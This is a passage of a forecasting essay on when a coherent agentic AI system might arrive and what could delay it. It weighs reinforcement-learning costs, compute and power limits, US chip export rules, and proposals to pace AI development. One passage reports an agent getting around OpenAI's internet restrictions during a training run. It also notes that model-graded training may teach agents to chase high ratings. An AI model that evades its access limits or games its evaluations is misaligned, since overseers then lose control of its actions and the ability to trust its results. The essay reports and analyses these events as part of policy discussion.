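The survey milestones could be reached without any single system keeping its objectives from one job to the next. Machines could do every task or occupation better than people even if each job had its own specialized machine, as in Drexler's proposal for many separate services. Some of those machines would still need to be coherent within long tasks.

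| Milestone | Coherence within a task | Coherence across tasks | Consistent preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS system | Partly, for the tasks it automates | Open | Open |
| Automated Coder | Likely for software work | Open | Open |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Yes, for AI research | Open | Likely within AI research |
| TED-AI or superintelligence | Very likely | More likely, but not implied | Likely |
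| Every task or occupation automated | Yes, but perhaps in separate machines | Open | Open |

TED-AI is therefore the best available stand-in for a coherent agentic system, but its date is one of those the AI Futures Model supports least well. The model is built to predict progress in AI research, and its creators describe the step from there to general ability as very rough.

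## What could delay the arrival?

The earliest forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down and, for the most part, that technical progress continues at its recent pace. Either assumption could be wrong. A delay could affect AI's capabilities, its coherence or both, but it would postpone the first coherent agentic system only if it held up whichever test AI companies pass last.

### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

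The commentary *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning's share of training compute could not keep rising for long. Suppose a company raises that share from 1% to 50% in two years while its total training compute grows 3.5-fold a year. Its compute for reinforcement learning grows about 600-fold over the two years, or about 25-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so growth soon falls to 3.5-fold a year.

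If the time horizon lengthened by the same factor with every tenfold increase in that compute, each doubling would then take 2.6 times as long. The doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about nine, and agents would reach a time horizon of one working year in early 2031 instead of mid-2028. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that all progress comes from one input. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a return to doublings every seven months, which would move the date to early 2030.

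The slowdown hadn't appeared by late 2026. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview scored about 161 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

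For much of the year, time horizons were a poor check on whether the best models were improving more slowly, because METR's tasks could not measure those models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) warned that the best models were close to exhausting the tasks. According to *The benchmarks have blinked first*, METR could say only that the horizon of Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

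Progress in 2026 also doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is still improving models as much as before. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast that February, so better pretraining could have hidden weaker gains from reinforcement learning. The 80% horizons are slight evidence of this. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that they rose quickly until o3 and then returned to their older, slower trend, and Opus 4.6 was roughly on that trend. But this pattern is based on only a few models, and the 80% horizon still reached three hours well before most forecasters expected.

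If the slowdown happens, it would delay the arrival by one and a half to three years, according to the calculations above. It would delay both capability and coherence within a task at the same time, because models learn to persist by training on long tasks. It would delay coherence across tasks less, because this training barely rewards it.

### When results come late or nobody can score them

Longer tasks also teach a model less for the same amount of computing. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* measures this in bits, the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If a model passes a task with probability p, learning whether it passed gives

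H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when the model passes half the time, 0.47 when it passes one time in ten and 0.08 when it passes one time in a hundred. Tasks that leading models pass half the time can take more than a million tokens, so a pass-or-fail score yields less than one bit per million tokens. In pretraining, by contrast, a model learns something from almost every word. The article estimates that reinforcement learning gives roughly a millionth as much information for the same computation.

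Progress could slow because models learn less from each unit of compute as tasks get longer. If the rate of learning were low but constant, companies would need a fixed multiple of the compute, and each further doubling would help as much as the last. The team of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used 130 billion tokens, and a score based only on whether they succeeded would have taught them at most one bit. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* cites Steve Newman's warning that a model would learn very slowly if each project took a month and taught it a single bit.

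Agents can often finish a month of human work in much less than a month, so time is a real obstacle only when the results of the work take long to appear. Testing a new drug takes years, however fast an agent designs it. A developer running one year-long project at a time would get ten results by the end of 2036. Running a thousand projects at once would produce more results, but each would still take a year.

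It is harder to train an agent on tasks where success is hard to define than on tasks where success only becomes clear late. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them in choosing goals. It describes how employees progress from fixing a broken export button, to finding out why a network slows down, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. Nobody can write an automatic test for that last task, and if a model judges the answers instead, training may teach the agent to get high ratings rather than make good decisions.

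Developers can work around the problem by rewarding partial progress or by using historical questions whose answers are now known. Patel suggests testing whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The original discovery took centuries, but a grader could check the AI's answer the same day. This method works less well for business strategy, because no one knows what would have happened if a company had made the other choice.

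If judgement learned on such problems carries over to new ones, the delay might be only months. If it doesn't, agents could need two to five more years to work reliably on open-ended projects, though no measurement supports a precise figure. The delay would mainly affect coherence within a task. Agents would keep getting better at tasks that a program can score, but people would still steer the agents' longest projects.

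### Models that don't learn on the job

People learn a great deal about a project over months of working on it, but a language model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, so it keeps only what fits in its context window or its notes. Patel argues that this lack of basic learning abilities makes models much less productive at work. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

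An agent's notes preserve the wording of a goal very well. "Cut the clinic's waiting times" is a single line that the agent can reread every morning. But the agent has to learn how to apply it, including which doctors will accept a new rota, what the manager really cares about, and why the last attempt failed. When it writes its notes, it may not know which of these details will matter later.

Repeated summaries make this worse. If an agent summarizes its own summary 300 times and each summary keeps 99% of the details that matter, about 5% of them survive, compared with about 74% if each summary keeps 99.9%. An agent that keeps its original records and searches them can avoid most of this loss, but it must recognize there is something to search for.

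If better notes and search are enough, the delay may be only a few months. If models need a new way to update their own parameters safely, the delay could last years, because no one can predict when such a method will be invented. Patel expects automated AI research to produce generally capable systems within about a year of a model such as GPT-7 or GPT-8, which would make the delay short.

Learning on the job would help coherence within a task but could damage coherence across tasks. Two copies of a model that start with the same priorities could develop different ones if the first spent six months at a hospital and the second at an advertising agency. A company that got its models to learn on the job might therefore also have to find a way to keep that learning from changing what each copy is trying to achieve.

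### Money, chips and power

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that spending on training grew about 2.6-fold a year and that a dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computation each year. Together, these imply that training computation grew about 3.5-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* gives a similar figure, three- to fourfold, and says that continuing this growth after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

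To see why, suppose a company spends $10 billion on computing in 2026 and increases it 2.6-fold every year:

| Year | Yearly spending |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $10 billion |
| 2028 | $68 billion |
| 2030 | $457 billion |
| 2031 | $1.2 trillion |
| 2036 | $141 trillion |

The last figure is more than the whole world now produces in a year, so spending can't keep growing at this rate until the end of 2036. If spending levelled off in 2030 and only chips continued to improve, a 3.5-fold increase in computing would take more than four years instead of one. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this is why some people inside AI companies expected powerful AI either fairly soon or much later, and thought it less likely to arrive in between.

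Electricity creates a similar limit. If computation per watt improves as fast as computation per dollar, power use has to grow as fast as spending. A company that used one gigawatt in 2026, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need 46 gigawatts in 2030. That is roughly a tenth of average US electricity use.

Turning money into working chips also takes time. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, expects that most of the large systems Nvidia announced for 2027 won't be in place until 2029. A company that decides to double its computing power therefore can't necessarily do so the same year.

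These limits would cause delays of months before 2030 and possibly several years afterwards. They mostly delay capability. They would affect coherence less directly, by allowing fewer experiments and less training on long tasks.

### How much does training compute matter?

Anthropic's disclosures of 4 December 2026 weaken the case that training compute will determine the pace of AI progress. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's statement that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Outsiders had assumed much more compute. Kaplan said that algorithmic progress had outpaced the growth in compute.

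Sam McCandlish disclosed the same day that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much, but he still considers compute an important foundation for AI research. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos, to have used more.

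Better algorithms could depend on large computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If many methods work like this, some apparent progress in algorithms comes from increasing scale and would fade if scale stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and runs don't grow much in that time.

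A limit on the size of training runs would probably delay the first coherent agentic AI system by months rather than years. A shortage of chips for experiments would delay it longer, since researchers need experiments to find better algorithms.

### The November rule on remote access

US export controls already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is designed to stop this, according to BIS (2026), the US export control agency. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

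"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that total, and chips in linked data centers are counted together. Operators that already provide such access have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US companies.

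Chinese laboratories expect US chip curbs to affect them quickly. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot usually waits six months between major releases, but expects to wait 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing. Its rival Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but might now release it in the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap with competitors could reach nine months. Western companies are also contributing to these delays by trying to stop rivals from training on their models' answers.

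The rule could delay Chinese models by months, and perhaps by years if it lasts. It would barely change the date of the first coherent agentic system, because American companies are ahead and keep their access to chips. Its indirect effect could be larger, since a longer lead over China gives American companies more room to slow down.

### Pauses and proposals to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The letter did not slow development, but it helped make pacing a practical question. By August, the introduction to Fist's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* called the use of AI to design better AI the biggest issue in the debate over pacing.

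OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an accident in a training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The pause probably delayed capability by no more than the 11 days it lasted.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a policy of slower AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that work on preventing risks needs time to catch up with capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It proposes requiring companies to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they use a significantly more capable model to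 improve future ones. Under the proposal, a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

During the wait, researchers would continue to use the previous model. How much this slows their work depends on how much better the new model is, so a wait of fixed length would matter little at first and more as recursive self-improvement speeds up. If AI were improving at twice the pace that prevailed before it sped up research, a 60-day-old model would be behind by about four months of progress at the earlier pace. If AI were improving at ten times that pace, the model would be 20 months behind.

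*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both estimate the delay with the AI Futures Project's model. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Lifland also estimates the effect of a voluntary 14-day wait by Anthropic and a delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) examines a different policy, which would let companies use at most 15% of their compute to make AI more capable.

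| Measure | Estimate by | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Lifland | About 2 months for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5–5 months for TED-AI |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks for TED-AI |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days for superintelligence |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Lifland | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
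| 15% cap from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean | About a year for an explosion of AI progress |

The first four rows agree well, but they come from closely related models, so the agreement adds little evidence. Lifland generously assumes that the long wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, and a company could avoid it by releasing many modest updates. The pretraining delay sets progress back so little because Anthropic's other research continues, so the later run can use better methods. Lifland suspects that the model slightly underestimates the setback.

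### Too little, or impossible to enforce?

Many critics want a much longer delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add at most 84 days. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

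Other critics doubt that competitors would slow down at all. Scientific American quoted one about an earlier Anthropic call for a pause: "I’m not even talking China—Elon Musk would never slow down." It also reported suspicions that such calls serve Anthropic's business. Amodei rejects the charge that his company gives up nothing. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he calls a six-week delay very substantial when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. That narrow gap also means a voluntary slowdown is unlikely to last long, because a company that waits half a year alone may lose its lead and with it much of its influence.

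A poorly chosen limit could make some coherence arrive sooner. OpenAI proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan objected that GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index against o3's 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. According to Faisal, Kaplan also warned that companies might respond with smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the stage that teaches agents to persist, so such a limit could slow general capability while improving coherence within a task.

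Slowing down may not delay coherence across tasks. Anthropic delayed its run partly to improve the model's alignment, which can include teaching it to apply the same priorities in every task. If companies move people and chips from capability research to this work, they may delay highly capable AI by a year without delaying AI with consistent objectives.

### Prospects in the new Congress

So far, American states have led in regulating AI, and politicians in Washington have argued over whether federal law should override state law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are building. Amodei wants any federal bill to set minimum standards and let states go further in most areas. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

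A law may well come too late to delay the arrival. If Congress passed one in late 2027 and an agency needed a year to write the rules, a waiting period would begin in late 2028. The AI Futures Project's latest median dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher are all earlier than that. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello, because both move slowly.

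If those forecasts are a few years too early, the law would take effect in time to slow development. A 60 to 90 day wait alone would delay capability by months. A strict cap on research compute would delay it by about a year, or longer if Congress kept the cap in place. A serious accident could make such a cap much easier to pass. An enforced agreement between the United States and China could last for many years, and is the only deliberate slowdown that could by itself delay the first coherent agentic system past 2036.
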